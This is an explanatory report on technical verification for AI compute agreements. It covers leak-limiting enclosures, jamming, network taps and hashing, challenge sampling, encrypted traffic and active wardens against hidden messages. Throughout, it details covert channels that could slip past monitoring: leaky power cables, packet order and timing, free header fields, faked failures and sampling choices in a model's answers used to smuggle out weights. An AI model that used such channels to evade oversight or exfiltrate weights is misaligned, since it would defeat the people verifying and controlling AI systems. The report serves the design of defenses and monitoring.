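MIRI aims to limit leaks to a few kilobits a second. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, is 560 billion bits. At 5 kilobits a second, moving it in or out would take about three and a half years, by which time it would probably be obsolete. Training over a connection that slow is even less realistic, because the heavily compressed training that Scher and Thiergart considered needs 13.1 megabytes a second, about 21,000 times as much.

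A channel of 5 kilobits a second can still carry about 150 to 300 tokens of text a second, at the 16 to 32 bits per token that Cankaya assumes. That is 13 to 27 million tokens a day, the length of a hundred novels or more. MIRI calls this rate borderline useless for running models covertly across several sites, especially if the Prover must also wipe the machines' memory from time to time. It is a tiny share of the text that hundreds of chips can generate, but a government that wants a model's help in planning a cyberattack does not need all of that output.

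A limit of 5 kilobits a second protects well against moving whole models but poorly against moving their outputs and other small files. Cankaya's system overview ranks using an approved model for a banned purpose as the hardest violation to detect. The weights are already inside in that case, so only requests and answers have to pass. At that rate, a short result would take almost no time to send. A megabyte of source code would leave in 27 minutes, and a 100-megabyte add-on that adapts an existing model to a new task could enter in less than two days.

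The limit's effect also depends on whether it applies to a whole building or to part of one. MIRI describes a limit for each rack or pod, and its example encloses eight Nvidia racks with 72 chips each. A site with 100,000 chips would have about 174 of these enclosures. If each leaked 5 kilobits a second, the site would leak about 870 kilobits a second, enough to extract the 70-billion-parameter model in about a week. That rate is well above the 160 to 320 kilobits a second that Cankaya's earlier note gives for extracting 0.01% of what a cluster of this size can write.

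A Prover who tried this would have to hide 174 transmissions instead of one and also get the data out of the building. That is a serious deterrent for a covert adversary. A treaty would still have to set the limit for the whole site and divide it among the units, so each unit's share would be much smaller than 5 kilobits a second.

The verification cluster needs far stricter protection, because the Verifier's own programmable machines handle the Prover's models and customer data there. According to Cankaya, even a few leaked bits could matter. But the cluster may be as small as three racks, so extreme precautions are more practical there than across a whole data center.

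### Walls, filters and conversion of light

A millimeter of steel is practically opaque to radio at the frequencies used in the 2020 experiment, and MIRI prices the raw steel for an enclosure around eight racks at under $450. Some existing enclosures built to a US National Security Agency specification weaken radio signals by 100 dB, which would be ample. But AI racks need openings for large flows of air, thick power cables, water and many fibers, and these openings cause almost all the difficulty. MIRI's cheaper design uses bent conduits for them and relies on jamming to mask the signal that still escapes.

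Power cables are harder to block because they have to conduct. A filter can stop high frequencies, but it must let the power through, and commercial filters of the highest grade typically also pass signals of up to several kilohertz. MIRI calculates that an unfiltered band 10 kilohertz wide could carry 10 to 67 kilobits a second per cable. A unit with 64 cables could therefore leak between 640 kilobits and 4.3 megabits a second, at least a hundred times the target, if it relied on filters alone. MIRI expects jamming to reduce each cable to tens of bits a second. At 30 bits a second each, the 64 cables would still leak about 2 kilobits a second, a large part of what the unit is allowed to leak across all routes.

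Fibers have a different weakness. Besides the data that a tap reads, their light can carry extra colors or slight variations that the tap's sensor ignores. The remedy is optical-electrical-optical conversion. At the boundary, a device controlled by the Verifier turns the incoming light into electrical bits and then produces new light from them, so that none of the Prover's own light leaves the enclosure. (Messages hidden in the bits themselves survive this and need a separate defense.)

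A self-contained unit that serves users needs only a handful of standard converters. Units that pretrain a model together would need hundreds each, which MIRI estimates would cost a single-digit percentage of the servers' price. Where that is too expensive, MIRI suggests switching one sensitive detector at random among many fibers and keeping its exact abilities secret, so that the Prover can't be sure what the detector would miss.

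Sound is easier to block. Metal panels reflect nearly all of it, and air gaps between the racks and soft mountings under them interrupt its path through solids. Letting the cooling water fall through air inside a transparent tank interrupts the path through the water and would also expose a cable hidden in the pipe. To guard against tunnels, MIRI considers placing a plate of tempered glass under each rack, which would shatter if anyone drilled through it from below.

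### Jamming while listening

A jammer that hides the Prover's signal from its intended receiver would normally hide it from the Verifier's sensors too. Military engineers solve this with a practice called look-through. In one version, the jammer pauses briefly at times the Prover can't predict, and the sensors measure the signal during the pauses. In the other, the jammer runs continuously, and the sensors subtract its noise, which is known exactly, from what they receive.

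Engineers have achieved the second version with ordinary radios, removing all but about one part in 8,000 of the noise (39 dB). If the sensor raises an alarm at any signal as strong as the remaining noise, the Prover has to keep its signal 39 dB below the jamming to avoid detection. It could still send about 180 kilobits a second in a 1-gigahertz band. Cutting this to 1 kilobit a second takes another 23 dB, either from metal between the sender and the receiver or from sensors that listen for longer.

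The sensors could themselves expose secrets, because an antenna beside an AI rack may pick up more than signs of cheating. Popular Science's *How hackers can break into AI servers with an off-the-shelf antenna* describes an attack by researchers from the South Korean university KAIST and other institutions, who reconstructed the layer structure of AI models from the radio emissions of the chips running them, with up to 97.6% accuracy. The attack worked through walls and from up to six meters away, according to Nanowerk's *Single antenna can steal AI model blueprints through walls* (2026). It shows that radio emissions from AI chips can reveal secrets, though the result doesn't establish how much data a Prover could send on purpose.

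In Cankaya's overview, the sensors can send the Verifier only an alarm, and both sides check that the sensors behave as specified. This is hard to reconcile with the survey's idea of deterring the Prover by keeping some sensors' abilities secret. A Prover would have good reason to refuse a very sensitive receiver that it isn't allowed to examine fully.

### Inspection and teardown

Inspectors have to look for hidden equipment and check that the defenses still work. The lightest check is to switch on a jammer inside an enclosure and measure what leaks out, which inspectors could do for most units. Opening a server takes it out of service but can reveal undeclared drives or transmitters, and X-rays can show whether a component differs from a known good one.

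The most thorough inspections involve taking hardware to a laboratory and destroying it to examine it. MIRI is unsure whether even this favors the inspectors over a state that can hide circuits inside ordinary-looking parts. It has only an intuition that not knowing what a foreign intelligence agency might find would deter the Prover. Tearing down ten racks will also usually miss a change made to only a few of the roughly 1,400 racks at a 100,000-chip site.

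### Cost and state of the evidence

MIRI estimates that the parts cost $35,000 to $150,000 for each eight-rack unit. Eight racks at $4 million each cost $32 million, so the parts add 0.1% to 0.5%. Power filters probably account for most of the cost and much of the uncertainty, because manufacturers now build them to order, largely by hand. For the low end, MIRI doubled the price of a filter's main components to allow for assembly and testing. The whole estimate assumes mass production for data centers worldwide.

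Even the low end is about ten times the share that Cankaya estimates for taps at the edge, and it excludes guards, access control, inspectors and the hardware that inspections destroy. For a 100,000-chip site, the parts would cost between $6 million and $26 million. Tearing down ten racks once could cost $40 million, unless the inspectors destroyed only selected components. MIRI's claim that the defenses cost less than 1% of the cluster covers only the parts.

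All of this comes from a three-week desk study. MIRI recommends that the parties to an agreement build a prototype and let experts attack it before trusting the design. No such test appears to have been published since. In June 2026, Cankaya's overview still listed a hardware demonstration of look-through jamming as open work, along with filters and enclosures suitable for mass production. According to the overview, existing standards for secure rooms are inadequate for that purpose.

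Other proposals depend on the same untested step. For instance, *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes limiting how much unexplained data a model's outputs can carry, but it assumes that the machines are isolated and that all their traffic passes through one checkpoint.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* gave a skeptical reply in July 2026. It discusses an agreement that could fail if detecting a violation took several days. Its author, who disclaims expertise in verification, thinks side channels and attacks on the monitoring equipment would make high reliability very difficult to achieve, especially if a cheating state can use millions of expert-level AIs to look for weaknesses. Those AIs could not exceed the Shannon limit on a route whose signal and noise the Verifier has measured correctly, but they could search for a route missing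 from MIRI's list.

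## Recording traffic so that it can be checked later

Even if the tapped fibers are the only way out, the Verifier needs an unalterable record of what crosses them. The tap produces this record as the traffic passes, but the Verifier may not check a given part until months later. By then nobody can capture the traffic again, and a gap left by a faulty device looks much like one left by cheating.

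### One packet, step by step

Suppose a model writes the word "Hello" for a user. The word and its formatting form a payload of about 200 bytes. The network software adds headers in front and sends the result as an Ethernet frame, the unit of data sent over a single link.

The tap first converts the light in the fiber into bits and finds where the headers end and the payload begins. Cankaya suggests doing this with fixed circuits that read only the headers and never interpret the payload, because a device with fewer functions is likely to have fewer vulnerabilities for an attacker to exploit. An active tap must do at least this much parsing, because if it delayed traffic without regard to where frames begin and end, it could cut a frame in half and break the connection.

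Next, the tap feeds the payload into a hash function. The function takes in data piece by piece and gives its result at the end, so the tap can hash a long series of frames without storing them. Speed shouldn't be a problem at the edge. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that 100,000 chips writing answers at full speed send out about 320 gigabits a second. Twelve copies of a published circuit for the hash function SHA-3 could process about 410 gigabits a second and would fill 13% of a mid-range FPGA that costs around $4,000. This is only a calculation, and Cankaya knows of no commercial product that hashes traffic this way.

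The Verifier also has to know when the traffic passed, to match it to what the chips were supposed to be doing at the time. The tap can timestamp the traffic itself, as in Cankaya's research note, and at least one commercial tap does this to within 100 trillionths of a second. Timestamps added on arrival are less precise, but matching a hash to a particular minute of work doesn't require much precision.

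Finally, the tap signs the hash with a secret key and sends it to the Verifier. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the hash came from this tap and that nobody altered it on the way. A typical signature is 64 bytes, twice the size of the hash, so signing many hashes together saves space.

### Why the headers stay out of the hash

To answer a challenge, the Prover must supply the exact data that was hashed, but data centers don't normally keep headers. Some header values are random, such as the number from which a connection starts counting its bytes, and the receiving machine discards them once the data arrives. If the hash covered the headers, an honest Prover missing one of these values could not reproduce the hash and would fail the challenge.

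The alternative is to store the headers, which Cankaya expects would roughly triple the Verifier's storage. The usual headers take at least 54 bytes per frame and a hash takes 32, so storing both takes 86 bytes instead of 32, or about 2.7 times as much. The ratio is much higher if one hash covers many frames, since every frame still has its own headers.

A hash that leaves out the headers does not prove which machine sent the data, so the Verifier has to infer that from the position of the tap. The hash also doesn't cover messages hidden in the headers, so an active tap has to overwrite the fields that could carry them.

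Even the payloads can be hard to reproduce from a saved answer, because the operating system may split the same text into frames differently the next time. The Prover can either store the traffic as sent, which commercial recorders already do, or use network software that always splits text in the same places. Cankaya reports that such software produced identical frames in tests across several machines, but the research was still unpublished when he wrote.

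### Dropped, reordered and forged records

The hashes pass through the Prover's building on their way to the Verifier and, in the newer designs, through the Prover's equipment. Forged hashes are the easiest problem to notice, because a forger without the tap's key cannot sign them. Missing hashes are harder to notice. If the tap sends a batch at fixed intervals, as Cankaya's note proposes, the Verifier will easily see that a batch is missing, but may not see that a single hash is missing from a batch.

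In his overview, Cankaya asks readers whether the taps should also sign the root of a hash tree. To build the tree, a tap hashes its existing hashes in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single hash, the root, remains. Removing, changing or swapping any of the original hashes would change the root. The Verifier can therefore detect such changes by recomputing the root from the hashes that arrived and comparing it with the signed one.

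If the tap misses a frame, it will hash and sign an incomplete record, so signatures don't help detect the gap. An honest Prover would notice, because it recomputes every hash from its own copy of the traffic, but a dishonest one would have no reason to report the gap. The Verifier would need a second tap on the same link for comparison. Cankaya's proposal to use several devices from separate supply chains would provide one.

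### How much traffic goes into one hash

The hashing boundary is the amount of traffic that goes into a single hash. In an example by Cankaya and colleagues, it is 150 frames, each carrying one token. One user's prompt produces an answer of 120 tokens, and another user's produces 70. The first hash covers the whole 120-token answer and the first 30 tokens of the other. The next hash starts with the remaining 40 tokens and continues with the traffic that follows.

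Because the Prover runs the service and knows that each hash covers 150 frames, its manifest can list the prompts, answers and token ranges behind each hash. When the Verifier challenges the first hash, the Prover looks it up in the manifest and loads both prompts, both answers and the token ranges into the verification cluster. The cluster rebuilds the contents of the 150 frames byte for byte, hashes them and compares the result with the hash from the tap. It then replays the prompts. Replay does not always give the same result, which leaves some room for hidden messages.

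The Prover could also give the Verifier a simplified version of the manifest, with labels such as "answer to a prompt" or "file download", so that the Verifier could aim challenges at one kind of traffic. Without labels, according to Cankaya, the Verifier would have to challenge stretches of traffic long enough to contain complete files. A Prover who labels traffic falsely risks being caught, because the cluster checks the labels of everything the Verifier challenges.

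This example assumes that one answer leaves before the next begins, but in real traffic many answers overlap. At 10 to 100 milliseconds per token, a site that writes 200 million tokens a second is working on 2 to 20 million answers at once. Their frames leave mixed together, and 150 frames in a row could easily belong to nearly 150 different answers. The cluster would then have to load and replay part of each one to check a single hash. Sorting the frames by connection before hashing would avoid this, but it would require more memory and logic in a device that is supposed to stay simple. Cankaya's overview lists the best way to group packets as an open question.

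### What a year of records takes up

Cankaya and colleagues calculate the storage needed in a deliberately unfavorable case, where a site has 100,000 chips that each generate 2,000 tokens a second all year. Every token travels in its own frame with 200 bytes of payload, and the tap hashes each frame separately.

- 100,000 chips × 2,000 tokens = 200 million frames a second
- 200 million frames × 31.5 million seconds = 6.3 × 10¹⁵ frames a year
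- 6.3 × 10¹⁵ frames × 32 bytes = about 200 petabytes of hashes for the Verifier
- 6.3 × 10¹⁵ frames × 200 bytes = about 1,260 petabytes of traffic for the Prover

The Prover would need 45,000 disks of 28 terabytes each, which would cost about €22.5 million at €500 per disk. The Verifier's hashes would fill another 7,200 disks, costing €3.6 million.

A larger hashing boundary reduces the number of hashes, but each challenge then covers more work.

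| Frames in one hash | Hashes a year | Verifier's storage for a year | Tokens behind one challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3 quadrillion | 200 petabytes | 1 |
| 150 | 42 trillion | 1.3 petabytes | 150 |
| 10,000 | 630 billion | 20 terabytes | 10,000 |
| One second of traffic | 31.5 million | 1 gigabyte | 200 million |
| One month of traffic | 12 | 384 bytes | about 500 trillion |

If each hash covered a month of traffic, checking one would mean replaying a month of the whole site's work. Hashes that cover more traffic are also more likely to fail even when the Prover is honest, because a single lost frame spoils the entire hash. If the Prover loses one frame in ten million, about one in a thousand hashes covering 10,000 frames will fail, as will nearly every hash covering a full second of traffic.

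A hash tree could avoid much of this trade-off. The Verifier would keep only one root for each second, or about a gigabyte a year, and could still challenge a single frame. The Prover would then supply the frame and the 28 hashes that connect it to the root. The tap would compute about twice as many hashes. Cankaya mentions trees only as protection against dropped records, but this use seems at least as valuable.

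The Prover must keep its 1,260 petabytes of data regardless of the hashing boundary. Cankaya and colleagues suggest storing only the tokens and rebuilding the formatting by fixed rules. At four bytes per token, a year of tokens would take up 25 petabytes, or about 900 disks. This works only if the rules also reproduce details such as message numbers and creation times.

The €22.5 million pays for bare disks that hold one copy of one year's traffic. That is roughly half a percent of the cost of a site with 100,000 chips, assuming the site costs half as much as Colossus 1, which has 200,000. Storing two copies of five years' traffic would take ten times as many disks, or 5% or more of the site's cost. A second copy seems necessary because missing data count as an outright failure. If 1% of the disks died with no second copy, the Prover would be unable to answer about 1% of the challenges.

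Law may limit storage more than cost does. Cankaya expects that operators will be technically able to keep their traffic indefinitely, but he notes that whether this is legal will vary from case to case. Many users would probably object to a treaty that requires the storage of all their conversations.

### How many challenges are enough

If a share p of the hashes belongs to forbidden work, a randomly chosen hash is innocent with probability 1 − p. The chance that n random hashes are all innocent is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of hitting at least one guilty hash is:

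1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For the earlier example of 3,000 challenges, where p was 0.1%, this gives 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%. Reaching 95% confidence takes about 3/p challenges, or 300 for a share of 1%, 3,000 for 0.1% and 30,000 for 0.01%. As long as the sample is a small part of the record, the total number of hashes hardly matters, so a site ten times larger needs about the same number of challenges to rule out the same share of violations.

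But on a larger site, the same share amounts to more forbidden work. Cankaya uses the example of 200,000 chips that answer 17 billion requests a day. Ruling out violations above 0.1% would still allow up to 17 million forbidden requests a day. Lowering that limit to 17,000, or one in a million, would take about 3 million challenges. If a violation continues, the Verifier can combine challenges from different days. At 3,000 a day, it makes about 1.1 million in a year, enough to detect a steady share of about three in a million with 95% confidence.

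The formula also assumes, as Cankaya states in his derivation, that checking a hash of forbidden traffic always exposes the violation. If a check works only one time in ten, the effective share falls from 0.1% to 0.01%, and 3,000 challenges have a 26% chance of detecting a violation instead of 95%. Forbidden requests worded to look innocent could easily make checks fail that often.

The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. If a fault spoils one honest record in a thousand, 3,000 challenges will produce three false alarms on average and have a 95% chance of producing at least one. More challenges therefore help only if honest failures are much rarer than the violations the Verifier is looking for.

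Random sampling also works poorly if the evidence is in only a few places. Baker and colleagues discuss false records that join pieces of different training runs so that they look like a single run. Such a record is wrong only at the joins. If one of 10,000 segments contains a false join, checking 100 segments at random has a 1% chance of finding it. They propose running a test that takes little compute on every segment and fully replaying only a sample.

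The Prover must also be unable to predict which hashes the Verifier will choose, and the record must include all traffic. Work that leaves no trace in the record has p = 0, so the Verifier will not find it, however many challenges it issues.

### Is there time left for hidden work?

Successful challenges show that the declared work took place, but not how much of the chips' time it needed. Challenges alone therefore don't establish Cankaya and colleagues' claim that enough successes can rule out hidden work because the cluster would have had neither the time nor the spare capacity for it.

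Suppose a Prover's software is faster than the Verifier thinks and finishes the declared work in 80% of the available time. On a site with 100,000 chips, the remaining 20% is equivalent to 20,000 chips working full time. If each performs 400 trillion useful operations a second in training, a plausible rate for an H100, they could repeat the Llama 3.1 405B training run in about 55 days. The Prover would still pass every challenge. User demand also varies, which leaves chips idle at some hours even without faster software.

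To rule this out, the Verifier needs the accounting for chip time that the same authors recommend, which compares the chips' total capacity with the declared work. Baker and colleagues give a formula for the chip time that the declared work explains:

explained chip-hours = declared operations / (peak operations per chip-hour × utilization)

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. According to Baker and colleagues, it varies from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. The assumed utilization can decide whether the verified work accounts for all the chips. Suppose the 100,000 chips each have a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the verified work comes to 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. That work accounts for all the chips if the best achievable utilization is 20%, but for only half of them if it is 40%.

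The Verifier is safest assuming the highest plausible utilization, but an honest operator with mediocre software would then appear to have tens of thousands of unexplained chips. Baker and colleagues suggest narrowing the range of plausible utilization with data from similar work on similar clusters, theoretical models, and measurements such as power use, but they still expect large margins of error.

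The Prover can also exaggerate the declared work. It might count the same job several times, include code for calculations that never ran, or predict a model's answers without running the model in full. Baker and colleagues propose looking for near-duplicates, inspecting the code, and requiring the Prover to reproduce intermediate results as well as answers. They consider unused calculations the hardest to catch.

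In 2026, Cankaya outlined a more detailed method. The Verifier would simulate how much of the chips' memory, memory bandwidth and arithmetic units the declared work should use, and compare this with the cluster's actual output. All three matter because a chip that is waiting for memory may have spare arithmetic units. Exact replay would help by revealing the batch size (the number of requests a chip processes together), which strongly affects efficiency. Cankaya gave no results for this method and said that other researchers' work on the subject would appear later.

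The test described earlier for checking a cluster's starting state, which fills the chips' memory with known data, could also disrupt hidden work. A hidden training run would lose its progress unless a copy survived elsewhere. According to Cankaya, wiping a whole unit's working memory would take tens of minutes and wiping its solid-state drives would take hours, so a Prover would not accept this often. The engineering firm Amodo Design has begun experiments, which he describes as early.

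Taps on internal links could reveal hidden work more directly, but the Verifier would have to know how to interpret their logs. Baker and colleagues call this problem unsolved but suggest two approaches. The Verifier could work out from the declared code what the traffic should contain and compare that with the log, or reconstruct the code from the traffic.

Edge traffic is easier to check because replaying each prompt gives a definite expected answer. But login sessions, file transfers and scheduling messages also leave over the same links. Cankaya asks engineers how much of the outgoing traffic a Prover could explain from the incoming traffic, but gives no estimate. He also cites a demonstration by Hausenloy and Li in which a language model used readings such as power and temperature to judge whether chips were training or running a model. Tap logs are a different kind of data, so the demonstration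 does not show that a similar system could interpret them.

### Encrypted traffic

A tap can hash encrypted data as easily as readable data. Encryption becomes a problem during the challenge, when the verification cluster has to decrypt the data to check what they contain.

It is unclear how much of the traffic at a data center's boundary is encrypted. Cankaya's research note from April 2026 states that companies usually decrypt users' requests at distant access points, so traffic at the boundary is often already readable. In the gateway paper, from the same month, Cankaya and colleagues assume that traffic still arrives encrypted, because large operators also encrypt what they send between their own sites. The amount probably varies between companies and would have to be established for each site under a treaty.

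Encrypted traffic can still be checked if the operator holds the keys. The Prover stores each session's key with the recorded traffic and loads both into the verification cluster after the session ends. The keys take up almost no space. But a Prover who can choose the keys freely could hide messages in them. Cankaya and colleagues suggest that the two parties generate the keys jointly from random numbers, which would also fix in advance which key belongs to which session.

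Trusted execution environments are a more serious obstacle. These are protected areas of a chip that keep a program's data and keys secret even from the machine's operator. Cloud customers use them to protect their data from the cloud company. If the keys exist only inside the protected area and disappear after the session, the Prover cannot hand them over. The Prover could still supply encrypted data that matches the hash, but the cluster could not read or replay the request. The Verifier would learn little more than how much data passed and when.

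The simplest solution is for the treaty to ban this kind of encryption on tapped links. Customers would then lose some protection against a dishonest operator. Cankaya replies that edge taps could expose an operator who steals customers' data, since the stolen data would have to leave over a tapped link. But someone would have to search the records for the theft, and a foreign government may not care much about the operator's customers.

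Another option is to run the treaty's checks inside the protected area. Both states would then have to trust the chip's manufacturer, which is unlikely if the manufacturer is in one of them. An active tap could also obtain the keys by taking part in the encryption setup, but this would add complexity and probably some delay. Baker and colleagues suggest giving the keys only to chips that the Prover oversees, if the hardware allows it. Otherwise, the Prover would leave the protection off in normal operation and use it on a small part of the hardware for occasional tests.

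For internal traffic, encryption is mostly a problem with Nvidia's hardware. According to Cankaya, as of April 2026 Nvidia planned to extend trusted execution environments across its processors, AI chips and the NVLink connections between them. Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia chips, AMD's Instinct chips, and the chips of Cerebras and Groq did not encrypt traffic between chips. Most of the computing power behind leading AI models therefore ran on internal networks that a tap could read.

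Nvidia's encryption was also not yet practical for large training runs. On Hopper chips, it slowed transfers between the AI chip and the rest of the server. The Blackwell generation introduced a faster method, but it requires support from the server's main processor and a newer connection standard, which only the later Blackwell Ultra officially supports among Blackwell chips. Cankaya expected fast encryption across the whole network to require the Rubin generation or later. Nvidia's current racks belong to that generation, so the technical obstacle may disappear as operators replace older machines.

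## Removing hidden messages from permitted traffic

A matching hash proves that the Prover can produce the exact payload that crossed the tap, but the payload may still contain a hidden message. Two different requests for the weather could mean "yes" and "no" to people who agreed on the code beforehand. The gateway device also leaves headers out of its hashes, so a match doesn't verify them. A hash fixes the order in which payloads passed, but it can't show whether the Prover chose that order to convey something.

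The cryptographer Gustavus Simmons described the basic problem in 1984. Two prisoners plan an escape in letters that the prison warden reads first. The warden can miss a code when only reading the letters, but rephrasing them may destroy the code even if the warden never notices it. In networks, an active warden is an active tap that similarly alters packets to destroy hidden messages. According to Cankaya and colleagues, Fisk and colleagues prototyped one in software in 2003, and in 2020 Xing, Kang and Chen built NetWarden from repurposed switch hardware that handled 100 gigabits a second.

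The gateway device rewrites headers and delays packets using methods from this earlier work. Earlier designs relied on one trusted party to run the warden, but here neither state would accept a warden that the other controls. Most earlier studies of hidden timing signals also covered a single connection, whereas a Prover controls every connection that leaves the building.

### Rewriting the headers

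Some header fields are free, meaning the sender can choose their values without affecting delivery. The capacity of a free field is the number of bits it can hold multiplied by how often it occurs.

A machine that opens a connection picks a source port, a number that tells the other machine where to send its replies. The usual range has 28,232 values, so the choice can hide almost 15 bits. Under TCP, the protocol behind much of the internet's traffic, each side also picks a 32-bit number from which it starts counting its bytes. A data center that opened 10,000 connections a second could hide about 150 kilobits a second in the ports and 320 kilobits a second in the starting numbers.

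The device can set some free fields to a fixed value, as it does with padding (filler bytes that bring short packets up to a minimum length). But a connection's starting number needs to be random, because an outsider who can predict it may be able to hijack the connection. Neither party can be allowed to choose this number, because whoever did could use it to send hidden messages.

The Prover's machine and the Verifier's machine each commit to a random number before revealing it. They then combine the two numbers bit by bit, writing 0 where the bits agree and 1 where they differ. For example, 1011 and 0110 give 1101. The result is random as long as at least one of the numbers was chosen at random. A party could still refuse to reveal its number after seeing the other's, but the refusal would be obvious.

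The machines prepare these numbers in bulk so that no packet has to wait for a coin flip. The device uses the numbers strictly in order, and both parties can use passive taps on its output to check that each field contains the right one.

### Keeping connections working

When the device rewrites a header, it must remember what it changed, or the connection will break. For example, if a user's computer opens a connection from port 5000 and the device changes this to 41732, the data center will reply to port 41732, and the device must change that back to 5000. The device also checks that the reply comes from the expected port, because a machine that could choose its port could also use that choice to send hidden bits.

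If the device changes the starting sequence number of a TCP connection, it must also adjust every later packet in that connection. For example, if a machine starts at 1,000 and the device changes this to 700,000, the device must add 699,000 to the sequence number in each later packet from that machine and subtract 699,000 from each acknowledgment that comes back. The design has one table for connections opened from outside and another for those opened from inside, because the device must rewrite different fields for each.

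Cankaya and colleagues estimate that each TCP connection takes up about 200 bytes in these tables. NetWarden tracked 200,000 connections at once, which they consider more than a data center's edge would need. That may be optimistic, because a site with 100,000 chips could be writing 2 to 20 million answers at the same time, as calculated earlier. If every answer had its own connection, the tables would need 10 to 100 times as many entries as NetWarden held, taking up 0.4 to 4 gigabytes. Front-end machines can reduce the number of connections by bundling many answers into one, and Cankaya and colleagues suggest dividing the work among many smaller devices, perhaps one per pod.

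### Fixed timing and fixed order

Even after the headers are clean, the Prover can still send a message through the timing of packets. To prevent this, the device holds packets in a buffer and releases them on a fixed schedule. It also retransmits them using new light, so variations in the original signal don't get through.

With a 10-millisecond buffer on a 100-gigabit link, each release can hold up to 625,000 packets of 200 bytes. The Prover can still choose how many to send, and that choice can carry about 19 bits. At 100 releases a second, this comes to 1.9 kilobits a second.

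The order of packets can carry far more. Ten packets from ten different connections can leave in about 3.6 million orders, enough to encode almost 22 bits. If all 625,000 packets in a release belonged to different connections, their order could in theory carry 11 million bits, or 1.1 gigabits a second. An accomplice who watched the whole link could read the hidden message even if no single user noticed anything.

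To prevent this, the device would send a fixed number of packets per connection in each release and put the connections in a fixed order. The Prover could then signal only by opening and closing connections. Cankaya and colleagues expect this to carry much less information but don't estimate how much. A model that writes a token every 50 milliseconds has nothing to send in four out of five releases, so to keep the packet count fixed, the device would presumably have to fill the gaps with empty packets or release packets less often.

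Nobody has built the complete device. Its designers simulated it in Python, and the simulation processed about 39 megabits a second, roughly 2,500 times slower than a 100-gigabit link. They don't consider this very important, because Google has handled 37 gigabits a second on one ordinary server with professionally written packet software. But that software didn't have to stop an operator who controls all the traffic from sending hidden messages.

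### Diagnostics and faked failures

Payloads also have free fields, such as temperatures, fan speeds, power readings and precise times, because the Verifier can't work out what these values should have been. If each of 100,000 chips reported its temperature once a second with one unnecessary digit, those digits could carry about 330 kilobits a second, slightly more than a cheater would need to smuggle out 0.01% of the text in Cankaya's threat model. If the site instead reported a single average once a minute, the extra digit would carry about 0.06 bits a second.

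The gateway device does not alter these fields, so the treaty would have to limit them. The verification cluster could check compliance later because the hashes cover the payload. Cankaya suggests rigid formats that allow only one way to write any given message. Standards of this kind already exist for XML and JSON, two common data formats, because digital signatures also need identical content to produce identical bytes.

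A Prover can also break off an answer and blame a hardware fault. Cankaya and colleagues estimate the capacity of this channel from Meta's training of Llama 3, where the chips ran for about 50,000 chip-hours per interruption:

- 200,000 chips × 24 hours / 50,000 = 96 failures a day
- an answer of up to 8,000 tokens can stop at 8,000 points, or about 13 bits
- 96 × 13 ≈ 1,250 bits a day

This is about 1 kilobit a day, but the worst case could be higher. The Prover can also choose which of several million answers to interrupt, which adds more than 20 bits to each failure. More importantly, the estimate counts only hardware faults, at a rate taken from training. The same cluster might answer 17 billion requests a day. If software errors normally cut off one answer in 10,000, the Prover could fake 1.7 million failures a day without exceeding the normal rate. At 13 bits each, these would carry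 about 250 bits a second.

The Verifier can look for unusual failure rates in the hashed records. If that isn't enough, the device could interrupt some answers itself, so that nobody outside could tell its interruptions from the Prover's. Users would have to put up with the extra failures.

### Hidden choices in a model's answers

All these channels are small compared with the text itself. A language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a separate step, called sampling, draws one at random according to those probabilities. After "The cat", a model might give "sat" 60%, "lay" 30% and "slept" 10%. Any of the three would look natural, so a Prover who can pick freely among them can hide a message in the choice.

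The defense is to record the seed, the number from which the software derives all its random draws. The three words can be laid out along a line from 0 to 1, with "sat" covering 0 to 0.6 and "lay" 0.6 to 0.9. If the seed produces 0.42, the word has to be "sat", and a replay with the same seed will confirm it. (Many systems use a different calculation, but the seed also fixes its result.) The seed is a free field too, so it should come from the shared random numbers or another source the Prover can't steer.

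This would close the channel if replay always gave exactly the same probabilities. Replay often doesn't, because computers round after each step and the order of the steps affects the rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But if it first adds 0.4 and 0.4 to get 0.8, and then adds 100, it rounds 100.8 to 101.

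AI chips add up long lists of numbers, and the software may split the lists differently depending on how many requests it is processing together, which can slightly change the totals. A model's answer to one user can therefore depend on what other users are sending at the same time. Some models also route each token to one of several specialized parts, and the other tokens in the batch can affect the route. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a large Qwen model produced 80 different answers to the same prompt in 1,000 runs, even though it always took the most probable token.

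Rounding changes the probabilities only slightly. If the boundary between "sat" and "lay" moves from 0.6000 to 0.6001, the result changes only when the random number falls between those values. But a Verifier who doesn't want to accuse honest operators has to accept either word then, so the Prover can choose between them.

### Measuring what replay leaves open

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, measured how much a cheater could hide in these close calls. They assume an attacker controls the server running the model and tries to send out the model's weights inside ordinary answers. They also assume that the server has no other way to send data out and that an accurate log records every request, answer and seed.

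A separate machine checks a random sample of the answers. It reads each request together with the recorded answer and calculates the probabilities at each position, given the tokens that actually came before. It does this instead of generating the answer again because a single different token would change everything after it. Models also process existing text several times faster than they generate new text, so the check takes less computing time. The machine then uses the seed to estimate how likely it is that ordinary rounding produced each recorded token.

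The check divides tokens into three classes. A token is safe if rounding could plausibly explain it. It is suspicious if rounding can't explain it but the model still ranked it among its top few candidates. Any other token is dangerous. The suspicious class is useful because about 0.1% of honest tokens received the worst possible score in tests. In the main result, this class covers the top eight candidates, so a suspicious token can carry at most three bits. A dangerous token could carry about 17 bits, enough to pick out any token in the vocabulary.

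For 500 real chat prompts and a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, less than 0.5% of the theoretical maximum remained available to an attacker. Since the maximum is about 17 bits per token, this leaves at most about 0.09 bits, which Cankaya and colleagues round to 0.1. They then calculate:

- 200,000 chips × 2,000 tokens a second × 0.1 bits = 40 megabits a second
- 1 terabyte = 8 trillion bits, which takes 200,000 seconds, or 2.3 days

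Rinberg and colleagues describe the same result as slowing an attacker from about one day to more than 200. Both descriptions are correct, but they apply to very different amounts of traffic. Their example is a service that sends out about a terabyte a day, while 200,000 chips at full speed send out about 74 terabytes by the same measure, so half a percent of the chips' output is far more data.

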